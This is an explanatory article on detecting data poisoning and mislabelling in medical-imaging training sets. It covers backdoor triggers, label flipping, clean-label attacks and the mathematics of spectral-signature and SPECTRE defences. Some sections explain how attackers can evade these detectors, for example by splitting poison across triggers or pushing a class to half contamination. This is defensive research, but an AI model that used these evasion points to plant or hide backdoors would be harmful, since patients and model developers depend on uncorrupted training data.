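# Detecting poisoned and mislabelled training data in medical imaging

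## How medical imaging datasets are assembled and how training examples go wrong

Medical imaging models are programs, now mostly neural networks, that take an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of the skin and return a diagnosis, an outline of an organ or a draft report. They learn from examples, which are images paired with labels such as "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) or "no finding". The people who train a model often didn't take the images or write the labels themselves. They depend on hospitals, annotators, labelling software and strangers who share files, and a wrong example can enter through any of them. Some wrong examples are honest errors, but others could be data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns.

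Evidence on whether anyone can find poisoned or mislabelled examples comes from mathematical results, controlled experiments, audits of real collections, and documents such as case reports and rules, discussed here roughly in that order. Much of it depends on what a detection method assumes about clean data and whether hospital data meets that assumption, so this section first explains how hospital data becomes training data.

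### From the scanner to the training set

MIMIC-CXR is a public collection of 377,110 chest radiographs from emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, who created it, describe how they assembled it in unusual detail in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (2019). This section uses one of its radiographs as the example.

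The X-ray machine makes the first changes to the image. It may crop it, and it often burns text into the pixels giving the patient's position, the orientation and the time. Nobody can recover the original image afterwards. The file then goes to the hospital's picture archive in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, which stores data about the patient, scanner and study with the pixels. A radiologist reads the image and dictates a report, which the hospital's information system links to the image.

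Many staff handle the data at this stage. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, records staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the insiders who could insert altered samples during ordinary work. These staff would not have access to the model's code or the training infrastructure. The paper's attack scenarios are projections from threat modelling, not documented incidents.

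Before release, the hospital has to remove the patient's identity. Johnson and colleagues replaced the identifiers with random numbers, shifted each patient's dates into the 22nd century and cleaned the free text in the file headers. Software then searched the pixels for lettering and painted a black box over anything that might identify someone. Two reviewers checked each of 6,900 images and found no identifying information left. These changes protect privacy, but they also prevent an outside auditor from matching an image to the hospital's own copy by its original number or date. They make visual checks for poisoning harder too. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment on handwritten digits in which the backdoor trigger was a small square in the corner. Even unpoisoned images in the released collection contain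 black rectangles and stray lettering, so an odd patch on a radiograph is weak evidence of poisoning.

Some labels in medical imaging datasets rest on a biopsy and others on an expert's reading of the image, as Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025) note in *In the Picture*, and even a word like "opacity" has different meanings in different countries. The reference standard is the diagnosis used to judge whether a label is correct, established by biopsy, follow-up or expert panel. Expert labelling is expensive, so the makers of large collections have often used software to extract labels from the written reports. For MIMIC-CXR, two rule-based programs, NegBio and CheXpert, extracted labels for 14 categories from the reports without using the images.

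Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, compared the software with one radiologist who labelled 687 reports by hand. Where the software registered a mention of pneumothorax, the radiologist agreed 94.5% of the time. Agreement fell to 37.5% for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened shadow of the heart and great vessels) and 38% for "no finding". The last figure does not give the error rate of the whole collection, because the sample deliberately over-represented disease and held only 30 reports that the radiologist considered free of findings. A bigger limit is that the check could understate errors, because the radiologist compared the software with the report and so could not catch anything the original reader had missed on the film.

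Newer work replaces hand-written rules with language models. *Ran Score* (2026) developed a 21-label scheme from 3,000 MIMIC-CXR reports, and used 300 more to tune its prompts with clinicians and to build a reference standard from radiologists' readings. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison with the reports for ChestX-ray8, an earlier public collection, because the original reports are not available, as *VISION* (2024) points out.

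Labels are usually stored in a table separate from the images. Anyone who can edit that table can change a diagnosis without altering the image, and a mistake in matching rows to files can have the same effect. *Solve the Missing First Step* (2026) screened about 220 public medical datasets and used the lack of a reliable link between images and annotations as one ground for exclusion.

Researchers get MIMIC-CXR through PhysioNet, a repository that requires registration, training and a signed agreement. Johnson and colleagues also produced a converted version by reducing the images to 8-bit depth, evening out their contrast and saving them as compressed JPEG files. The JPEGs are easier to use than the original DICOM files, but their pixel values differ, so an exact comparison between the two fails even when nobody has tampered with the images.

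The agreement forbids users to share the images, and according to *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation*, the MIMIC-CXR team applies the ban even to images already in the public domain. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024), in *Copycats*, nevertheless found a copy of them on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can upload datasets, with no documentation or reference. They also counted 640 datasets on Kaggle, a similar site, that derive from or relate to the ISIC archive of skin-lesion photographs. Together these took up 2.35 terabytes, compared with 38 gigabytes for the originals. Some uploaders had cropped the images or added annotations, and several versions with around 13,000 downloads listed no source or licence. Anyone who uploads a copy to these sites can alter its images and labels. By contrast, experts check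 each collection in The Cancer Imaging Archive, according to *Navigating the unseen peril*.

Finally, a developer downloads several collections and pools them. *CXR-LLaVA* describes a model for interpreting chest X-rays whose developers gathered 592,580 frontal radiographs this way. Pooled collections can also become part of other collections. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examined 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 pairs of duplicates. In one case, scans passed from a segmentation challenge into a collection of abdominal CT scans and then into a third, larger collection. A poisoned or mislabelled scan would spread the same way, and the last user might not know where it came from.

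### Four faults

Suppose the film shows a pneumothorax and its label is correct. The three attacks below are invented illustrations.

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds a small bright square to this film and others like it, and relabels them "no finding". The square is the trigger, and "no finding" is the target class, the label the attacker wants the model to give images containing the trigger. A model that trains on these films can learn a backdoor, which makes it give "no finding" whenever the square is present and behave normally otherwise.

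In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes labels but leaves the images unaltered, so the attack needs no trigger. For example, changing "pneumothorax" to "no finding" on films from portable machines makes the model worse at detecting pneumothorax on such films.

A clean-label attack is harder to spot by eye. The attacker slightly alters the pixels of films that really are normal and keeps the correct label, "no finding". The aim may still be to plant a backdoor, but a radiologist who reviewed the films would agree with every label. Gao and colleagues point out that these attacks get past manual inspection because image and label remain consistent.

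Accidental mislabelling occurs in real datasets. While preparing MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues found a small number of pelvic and abdominal films among the chest radiographs and removed them.

A label flipped by an attacker can look identical to an honest mistake. A systematic pattern in the wrong labels is not proof of an attack, because labelling software also makes systematic errors, as the figures for the enlarged cardiomediastinum suggest. There may also be many innocent errors to search through. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) cites work in which up to 30% of a dataset's labels were wrong, though that figure does not come from medical imaging.

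### Why an ordinary test misses a backdoor

Developers normally judge a model on images they kept out of training. Crude poisoning shows up as a drop in accuracy on these images. Flipped labels for one small group of patients are harder to notice because they affect results on only a small part of the test set. A backdoor may not show up at all, because unaltered images almost never contain the trigger that activates it. In the experiments of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), which used ordinary photographs, backdoored models scored about 92–93% on the original test images, the same as a model trained on clean data.

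Developers often split one downloaded collection into a training part and a test part. If an attacker poisoned the collection before the split, some images with the trigger end up in the test part with the attacker's labels. A backdoored model predicts those same labels, so its answers count as correct.

### What the attacker and the defender know

Research on detection mostly starts from one threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker and defender can do. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), the attacker can alter some training samples and their labels but cannot interfere with the training process or the finished model. The attack could come from a malicious curator, a crowd worker or a compromised data source. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, the attacker also knows the network's design and the training algorithm,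 a cautious assumption for a defender to make. The defender has the data and the trained model but knows neither the trigger nor the target class.

Searching the training data can miss a backdoor. Gao and colleagues list six routes to a backdoor, and data collection is only one. The skin-cancer example in their review belongs to another, in which the attacker alters the weights of a pretrained model before someone else reuses it. A search of that user's training images would find nothing, because the attacker did not tamper with them. When hospitals train a model jointly without pooling their images, the central server does not have the data to search.

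Within the usual threat model, the defender works mainly with the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between the input pixels and the final scores. The first layer computes numbers from the pixel values, each later layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces a score for each label. The activations from a late layer, perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers per image, are the network's representation of that image. Each image can be thought of as a point in space, close to other images that the network treats alike.

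A network trained on a poisoned dataset assigns "no finding" to most images with that label because of how the lungs look, and to the triggered ones because of the square. If this difference is still present in the late layer, the triggered images should lie somewhat apart from the rest of their class. Two detection methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for this separation. But clean images may separate too. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues warn in *Copycats* that a model can learn a clinic's scanner as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Films from two scanners could then form two groups even without an attacker.

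### Scoring a detector

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, 20 of them poisoned. A detector gives every image a suspicion score, and the auditor flags the 50 images with the highest scores.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Clean | 34 | 946 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned images that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags, here 34 of 980, or about 3.5%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned, here 16 of 50, or 32%, so the auditor receives about two clean images for every poisoned one.

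Precision also depends heavily on how rare poisoned images are. Abtahi and colleagues imagine 250 of them in a training set of a million. With the same true-positive and false-positive rates, the detector would flag 200 poisoned images and nearly 35,000 clean ones, for a precision of about 0.6%. No hospital could have radiologists review that many images to find 200 poisoned ones.

All three figures depend on how many images the auditor flags. AUROC does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned image above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The 20 poisoned and 980 clean images in the table give 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one poisoned and one clean image. If the poisoned image has the higher score in 18,620 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. A detector with an AUROC this high can still have the 32% precision above.

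Attack success rate, which can't be read from the table, is the percentage of test images that the model assigns to the backdoor's target class after the trigger is added. If the model labels 184 of 200 pneumothorax films with the trigger as "no finding", the rate is 92%.

Both detection methods work on one class at a time, so the contamination of each class matters as well as the poisoning rate of the whole dataset. The poisoning rate here is 2%, but if all 20 poisoned images carry the label "no finding", and 400 images have that label, the contamination of that class is 5%.

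### What an auditor would like to have

Poisoned and mislabelled examples would be easier to find with a trusted reference set, whose examples are assumed to be correctly labelled and free of poison, against which to judge the rest. CheXpert, a Stanford collection of 223,458 chest X-rays, has something close to this. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that board-certified radiologists labelled 200 validation studies and 500 test studies, while software labelled the rest. The radiologists' work supports the labels on those studies, but it does not establish that the pixels are free of a faint trigger, which a radiologist would have no reason to look for.

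Provenance is the record of where an image and its label came from and what was done to them. With a complete record, an auditor could compare the image and label with the hospital's file. Such records seem to be rare for pooled data. Kirchhoff and colleagues list twelve earlier collections of three-dimensional scans. They rate the provenance of ten as "limited", and for the other two it consists of file names.

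## The mathematics of spectral signatures

An auditor with neither a trusted reference set nor a full provenance record can only compare the images with one another. The method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* does this by looking for a spectral signature, the trace that a poisoned group leaves in the direction of greatest variation among one class's activations. The auditor has to supply the suspect dataset and an upper bound on the amount of poison, and the results depend heavily on that guess.

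### The algorithm

Take again the 400 films labelled "no finding", 20 of which carry the attacker's bright square. The method has six steps.

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset, poison included.
2. For each class, record every image's activations from a late layer, average them, and subtract the average from each image's activations. This is called centring.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred activations vary most. If the centred activations form the rows of a matrix, v is its top right singular vector.
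4. Project each image's centred activations onto v and square the result. This is the image's score.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class. The number to remove is 1.5 times the assumed upper bound on the poison.
6. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

An image with activations r, in a class with average r̄, has the score ((r − r̄)·v)². If the network had only two activations per image, v might be (0.6, 0.8). An image with centred activations r − r̄ = (5, 10) would have a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 and a score of 121. An image with centred activations (1, −1) would have a projection of −0.2 and a score of 0.04. The score squares the projection because v and −v describe the same line, so the projection's sign is arbitrary.

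The method starts by training a network on the poisoned data, because the network has to learn the backdoor before its activations can reveal it. "Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" found that the same calculation on raw pixels gave a signal too weak to detect. It reports results for the second-to-last block of the network because, on average, the method removed the most poisoned images there. Choosing a layer this way requires knowing which images are poisoned, so a hospital auditor, who doesn't know, would have to choose without that information.

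The fifth step removes clean films as well as poisoned ones. With a bound of 5%, the algorithm removes 7.5% of the class, or 30 of the 400 films, so it removes 10 clean films even if it catches all 20 poisoned ones. It removes the same share from every class without first deciding which class the attacker targeted. A second class of 400 films with no poison therefore also loses 30, and the algorithm removes films even when the whole dataset is clean. A bound that is too low leaves poisoned films in the class. At 2.5%, the algorithm removes 15 films, so at least 5 poisoned ones stay.

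The published pseudocode defines the bound as a number of images, while the theory treats it as a share of the class. The two definitions are equivalent when all classes are the same size, but medical classes rarely are. Because the method removes 1.5 times the bound, a bound of 20 images would remove 30 images from a class of 400 and also 30 from a rare diagnosis with only 40.

### When the poison must stand out

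The method works if v points roughly from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. A lemma in the same paper gives a condition under which v must point this way.

Let ε be the contamination of the class, which has to be below one half. Let Δ be the difference between the average activations of the clean images and those of the poisoned images, so that |Δ| is the distance between the two averages. Suppose that neither group, taken alone, has a variance above σ² in any direction. The lemma then requires

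|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

If this holds, there is a cut-off distance along v with less than a fraction ε of the clean images beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images within it.

The proof starts from the covariance of a mixture. The average of the whole class lies on the line between the two group averages. It is close to the clean average because most images are clean: the clean average is ε|Δ| away and the poisoned average is (1 − ε)|Δ| away on the other side. Weighting the squares of these distances by the size of each group gives the variance that comes from the gap alone:

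(1 − ε) × ε²|Δ|² + ε × (1 − ε)²|Δ|² = ε(1 − ε)|Δ|².

The groups also have their own internal spread. A covariance matrix records the variance in every direction at once, and for the whole class it is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The poison contributes the last term, which adds ε(1 − ε)(u·Δ)² to an internal variance of at most σ² along any unit vector u.

Now compare two directions. Along the line joining the two averages, the total variance is at least ε(1 − ε)|Δ|². The direction v has the greatest variance of all, so it must have at least as much, yet only σ² of it can be internal spread. The remainder has to come from the gap, which gives

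(v·Δ)² ≥ |Δ|² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

Under the lemma's condition, the subtracted term is less than a third of |Δ|². So (v·Δ)² is at least two thirds of |Δ|², and therefore at least 4σ²/ε. This means the two averages are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

The final step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape. At most a share ε of a group lies further than σ/√ε from the group's average. If the averages of the two groups are at least twice that distance apart, a cut-off between them can leave at most a share ε of each group on the wrong side.

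The published proof makes a small error here by omitting a factor of (1 − 2ε). The score measures distance from the class average regardless of side, so the usable gap is (1 − 2ε) times the gap along v. At 5% contamination, the corrected argument just barely holds. At higher contamination, the constant must be larger than 6, and it grows without limit as ε approaches one half. The original paper describes its constants as somewhat arbitrary, so the 6 is not a sharp boundary. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed at shorter distances.

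With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.05, the lemma requires |Δ|² ≥ 120, a distance of about 11 standard deviations. Because activations have many dimensions, this can still be small compared with the distances between clean images. If a layer has 512 activations that vary independently with variance 1, two random clean images are typically about 32 apart. The poisoned group can therefore satisfy the lemma while each of its members is closer to the clean average than most clean images are to each other. This is why searching for images far from the average works poorly, and why the method needs a direction along which to compare them.

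The lemma also does not guarantee that the algorithm will remove every poisoned film. If we read its probabilities as proportions of the 400 films, all 20 poisoned films lie beyond the cut-off, but up to 18 clean ones may too. The algorithm removes only 30, so in the worst case 8 poisoned films would remain. This bound relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which is very pessimistic for ordinary bell-shaped data, where groups 11 standard deviations apart would hardly overlap.

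The paper also gives a version of the lemma for finite samples, such as a real class of images. This version replaces the 6 with a 10, which raises the distance in the example to about 14. It requires on the order of d log n/ε images, where d is the number of activations and n is the number of images in the class. The paper does not state the constant factor, but if it were 1, a layer of 512 activations at 5% contamination would require roughly 120,000 films in the class. The method has worked on classes of about 5,000 photographs with more than 512 activations, so the requirement is far from necessary. However, the lemma gives no assurance for a class of 400.

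### A hospital that looks like an attack

The lemma limits the variance of the clean images in every direction. Suppose one hospital's scanner shifts the activations of all its films. The example below uses illustrative numbers and assumes, for simplicity, that this shift is perpendicular to the poison's.

Of the 380 clean films, 76 (a fifth) come from this hospital, and their average lies at a distance of 7 from the average of the other clean films. The poisoned films make up 5% of the class, and their average lies at a distance of about 11 from the overall clean average. Within each of the three groups, the variance is 1 in every direction.

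Along the hospital's direction, the clean films have a variance of 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 7² = 8.84. The poisoned films have a variance of only 1, so the variance for the whole class is about 8.4. Along the poison's direction, the variance is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 120 = 6.7. The hospital's direction has the greater variance, so v points along it.

The poisoned films then have the lowest average score, about 1, because they lie near the class average along v. Films from the hospital lie 5.6 from that average and score about 32 on average, while the other clean films score about 3. The algorithm would therefore remove 30 of the hospital's 76 films and keep practically all the poisoned ones. The new model would be trained on fewer films from that hospital and would still contain the backdoor.

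This example doesn't contradict the lemma, because the lemma's condition no longer holds. σ² is now 8.84 instead of 1, so the lemma requires a distance of about 33. Here the poison would account for more variance than the hospital's shift at a distance of about 12.5, but an auditor who knows only the largest clean variance can't count on that. If the attacker had poisoned films from the same hospital, the poisoned films would share its shift and receive high scores, along with that hospital's clean films.

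The method can still work on a mixed class. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* describes a test on photographs in which cats and dogs formed a single class, "pets", and the algorithm removed every poisoned image added to that class. The trigger evidently shifted the activations more than the difference between a cat and a dog did. Whether a trigger on a radiograph would have a larger effect than the difference between two hospitals depends on the trigger, the network and the hospitals.

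### Failure at the half-way point

More poison ought to be easier to find, and at first it is, since the term ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² grows with ε. But the poison also drags the class average towards itself. Suppose v points exactly along the line between the two groups, which are 11 apart. Their averages then lie at these distances from the class average:

| Contamination | Clean average | Poisoned average |
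|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.55 | 10.45 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| 40% | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 60% | 6.6 | 4.4 |

When 50% of the images are poisoned, the poisoned and clean groups are centred at equal distances from the overall average, on opposite sides. The gap between the groups hasn't changed, but squaring removes the sign, so the score doesn't separate them if their spreads are similar. Above 50%, the clean images have the higher scores.

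An attacker may not need much poison to get there. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, gives the contamination of the target class as

p/(q + p),

where p is the poisoning rate and q is the share of the dataset that the class held before the attack. The formula applies when the attacker takes images from other classes and relabels them. For the 400 films, q was 38% and p is 2%, which gives 5%. If the attacker aims 1% poison at a diagnosis that makes up 1% of the data, the contamination is 0.01/0.02, or 50%. A clean-label attack alters images that already belong to the class, so its contamination is p/q, and half as much poison is enough.

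The two measures are easy to confuse. In a dataset of 100,000 films, the rare class would now hold 1,000 genuine films and 1,000 poisoned ones. An auditor who correctly guesses that 1% of the dataset is poisoned, and applies that bound as a share of each class, removes 30 of those 2,000 films. Applied as a count, the same bound removes 1,500 films from every class, and the scores don't help the auditor choose which films to remove.

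In Tamang's own experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equal classes, poisoning 10% of the dataset brought the contamination of the target class to 50%. The backdoor had an attack success rate of 97.2%, while the spectral score had an AUROC of 0.545, barely better than chance. Tamang doesn't explain the low AUROC, but it matches the prediction in the table. A direction v unrelated to the trigger would also give a result near chance, and the published figures don't rule that out.

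The scoring method itself limits the AUROC, separately from this effect. Tamang replaces each raw score with its percentile rank within the class, so that scores from different classes are comparable. The top film in a clean class therefore gets the same rank as the top film in the poisoned class. Even a perfect ordering inside the target class could then give an AUROC of only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78 at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The measured values were 0.934, 0.811 and 0.545. The first two are fairly close to the maximum, but the third, at 50% contamination, is far below it. On chest radiographs in the same study, where contamination stayed at or below 28%, all the values were within 0.01 of the maximum.

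### SPECTRE

The hospital calculation went wrong because the clean images varied more in one direction than in others. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by rescaling the activations before searching for poison. It estimates how the clean images vary, then rescales so that they vary equally in all directions, which is called whitening.

In the hospital example, whitening would divide distances along the hospital's direction by about 3, the square root of 8.84. The variance in that direction would fall to just under 1, while the variance along the poison's direction would stay at 6.7, so the poison's direction would become the top direction.

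This assumes that the auditor knows the covariance of the clean images, which are mixed with the poisoned ones. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class would flatten the variance caused by the poison along with everything else. SPECTRE uses robust estimation instead. It looks for directions in which more points lie far out than a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve in many dimensions) would allow, discards the extreme points, and estimates again until it finds no such directions. It then uses the mean and covariance of the remaining points to whiten all the images.

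The theorem behind robust estimation requires on the order of d²/ε² images for d dimensions and a contaminated fraction ε, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 activations per image and 5,000 clean images per class, so they first reduce the activations to k dimensions using the top singular vectors. Even 20 dimensions at 5% contamination would require about 160,000 images if the ignored factors equalled 1, so the theorem motivates the method more than it guarantees the results. Reducing to too few dimensions can lose the direction of the poison, while keeping too many includes directions where the clean data is badly behaved. No fixed k worked in all their experiments, and SPECTRE chooses it automatically.

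SPECTRE also changes the score. The original method uses one direction, which an attacker can exploit by dividing the poisoned images among several triggers. If the 5% poison were split equally among three triggers that pushed the activations in perpendicular directions, the greatest variance due to poison in the earlier calculation would fall from 6.7 to about 3. SPECTRE's quantum entropy score is a weighted sum of the squared projections onto all k directions. It gives more weight to directions where the whitened data still varies too much, and a parameter α controls the weighting. At α = 0 the score is the squared distance from the centre divided by k, and as α grows without limit it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 throughout.

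SPECTRE still needs an assumed upper bound on the number of poisoned images and still removes 1.5 times that number, but only from the class with the highest average score after whitening. This rule picked the poisoned class in every tested attack with a success rate above 33%. Clean classes therefore no longer routinely lose images, although a completely clean dataset would still lose some from its highest-scoring class.

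The table shows how many poisoned images each method removed in tests with about 5,000 clean images in the target class. In every row except the last, the poisoned images were trucks labelled as deer.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Original method | SPECTRE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One trigger | 500 | 471 | 500 |
| One trigger | 125 | 0 | 122 |
| Two triggers | 500 | 172 | 495 |
| Three triggers | 125 | 0 | 122 |
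| Three triggers, dogs labelled as cats | 125 | 6 | 1 |

In the second row, the original method removed only clean images, and the attack success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining. The last row shows that SPECTRE can fail too. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges clean and poisoned images at an earlier layer than the one they examined.

Their ablation, which switched off parts of the method, supports the explanation of why it works. With three triggers and 250 poisoned images, the method removed none of the poisoned images without whitening, 119 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 245 when it used the robust covariance.

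*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) gave a mathematical justification for this kind of filter a year later. It proves that the filter removes nearly all the poison if the distance between the groups, measured after whitening, exceeds a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ξ is a number below 1 that limits the spread of the poisoned group. In the older lemma, the required distance grows like 1/√ε. When contamination falls from 5% to 0.1%, the older requirement becomes about seven times as large, while the new one grows by roughly half. The two requirements can't be compared directly because the new constant is unspecified. The theorem also assumes that both groups are Gaussian and that ε is small, and the sample size it requires grows like d²/ε³, so rare poison requires a very large class.

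The Gaussian assumption is hard to justify for pooled hospital data, because a class drawn from several scanners may form several clusters. If a small hospital supplies about 5% of the films and its scanner shifts them as far as a trigger would, the robust estimator could discard them for the same reason it discards poisoned films.

SPECTRE has done less well in other settings. Wang and colleagues tested it in federated learning, where participants train a model together without pooling their data. With 3% of participants malicious, the attack success rate eventually approached 100% over 12,000 rounds of training, because a little poison got past the filter in each round. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that SPECTRE worked in some cases on training sets condensed into a few synthetic images, but its accuracy never rose above 50% on one of the photograph collections,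 even though the testers had specified which class to search.

### Recent changes to the score

Several newer variants change a single step of the original calculation. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the projection without squaring it, and flags images that score well above the average instead of removing a fixed share. Keeping the sign would preserve the separation at 50% contamination, when the two groups lie on opposite sides of the mean. However, the sign would not show which side is poisoned, because v and −v are equally valid, so a rule that flags only high values needs a way to choose between them.

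*Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) measures activations relative to the average for clean validation images instead of the class average. In the half-way calculation, this would put the clean group at distance 0 and the poisoned group at |Δ|, whatever the level of contamination. But the method requires a trusted reference set, and the published procedure starts from samples already known to carry the trigger, so it would need adapting before anyone could use it to search a training set.

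The most thorough recent study of these settings, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026), examined models that process computer code, so its numbers may not carry over to images. It varied the number of singular vectors from 1 to 50 and removed a fixed 10% or 15% of the data instead of assuming a poisoning rate. The usual settings were not the best in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In one of these, the attack still succeeded every time under the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time under better ones. No single configuration was best in every scenario. Removing a fixed share of the data also still depends on a guess about the poisoning rate, since 15% is 1.5 times the highest rate in the study.

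Le and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned examples removed (the true-positive rate) was only weakly related to the attack success rate after retraining. A high true-positive rate is therefore poor evidence that the backdoor is gone. A direct check requires retraining the model and testing it with the trigger, but an auditor of real hospital data would not have the trigger.

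## Why no method can find poisoned data without assumptions about clean data

Spectral signatures work only if clean images vary little in every direction, and the theory behind SPECTRE requires clean images to follow a bell curve. A method without such conditions would suit hospital data better. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no such method can exist, because a trigger is another feature of the images and clean data could contain the same one.

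This argument rests on examples rather than a theorem. In one, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the labels. Models trained on the result were more likely to answer "cat" when a hat was added to a test image. A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, so there is no obvious basis for a detector to flag it. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10.

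### One marker with two histories

In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 chest films, 200 of which are labelled "pneumothorax". Sixty of those 200 have a small white "P" in the upper corner, and no other film has one. All the labels are correct.

Suppose first that an attacker with access to the exported files pasted the "P" onto 60 pneumothorax films and left the labels alone. This is a clean-label attack with "pneumothorax" as the target class. A model trained on these films can learn to associate the "P" with pneumothorax, and the attacker can later add a "P" to a normal film to get that diagnosis.

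Now suppose the mark comes from hospital routine. The emergency department's portable X-ray machine burns a "P" into every film. The research team was short of pneumothorax cases, so it exported only the pneumothorax films from that machine.

Two histories, one with an attack and one without, can produce the same 1,000 files. A detector that uses only the files must therefore report an attack with the same probability, q, in both cases. It is wrong with probability 1 − q if there was an attack and q if there was none. These probabilities add up to 1, so if the histories are equally likely, the detector is wrong half the time. Training a network on the files first doesn't help, because identical datasets produce the same models, apart from chance differences in training.

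### A theorem

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version. The detector has to decide whether a training set of N images contains poison, given the training set and the exact probability distribution of clean images, which is far more than any auditor has. The clean and poisoned distributions must differ by a total variation distance of at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap, so a small β means they differ greatly.

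If there are infinitely many possible images, every detector has some case in which it does no better than guessing. If the number of possible images is finite but large, call it M. A detector that keeps its error below α in every case then needs roughly

N ≥ √(βM · ln(1/(2α))).

The square root comes from the birthday problem. Suppose all M images are equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws poison from a secret subset of βM images. Until an image repeats, draws from the subset look exactly like draws from the whole set. Repeats become likely only once the number of draws approaches the square root of βM.

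For CIFAR-10, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound is 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images. For films of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 grey levels, the same formula gives a number with more than 60,000 digits.

These numbers are less discouraging than they sound, because the theorem covers every possible clean distribution, including pure noise, and every kind of tampering, even if it has no effect on what the model learns. Radiographs are much more regular than arbitrary data, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in specific scenarios. The bound also disappears when β is 0, because a detector given the clean distribution can then recognise poison as data that never occurs in it.

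### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences into four groups by what they assume. Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering assume that the network's activations for poisoned images are separate from those for clean images. An attacker who knows this can design poison whose activations don't separate from the clean ones. The 60 marked films may well separate, but they would separate in both histories.

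Other defences rely on an assumption about the trigger, for instance that it is small. The hat is too large to fit this assumption, while the portable machine's "P" fits it but is not an attack.

Another possible assumption is that training on poisoned images doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. This is reasonable for films with false labels. But the 60 marked films are real pneumothorax cases, so training on them probably does improve accuracy on clean images, regardless of who added the marker.

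The remaining defences assume that the features a model needs appear on more images than the attacker can alter. They combine many models so that a limited number of altered images provably can't change the result. Khaddaj and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic because many useful features appear on only a few images. The features of a rare diagnosis with 40 films would be an example.

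### The strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as containing a "P".

To measure a feature's strength, take an image that has the feature and train models on data that excludes this image. Let g(k) be the average output for such images when the training data contains k others with the feature. The output is the score for the image's own label minus the highest score for any other label. The strength is the gain from one more example:

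s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If p images carry the trigger and each model trains on a random share a of the dataset, a typical model's training set contains ap triggered images. The assumption is that, at k = ap, the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature that appears in p images by at least a margin δ.

The argument for this assumption is that a successful attack requires g to rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. A model trained without poison shouldn't assign triggered images to the target class, so g(0) is low. Training on all the poison makes the model do so, which means g(p) is high. But the assumption needs the steep rise to be at ap, and the argument doesn't show where between 0 and p it happens.

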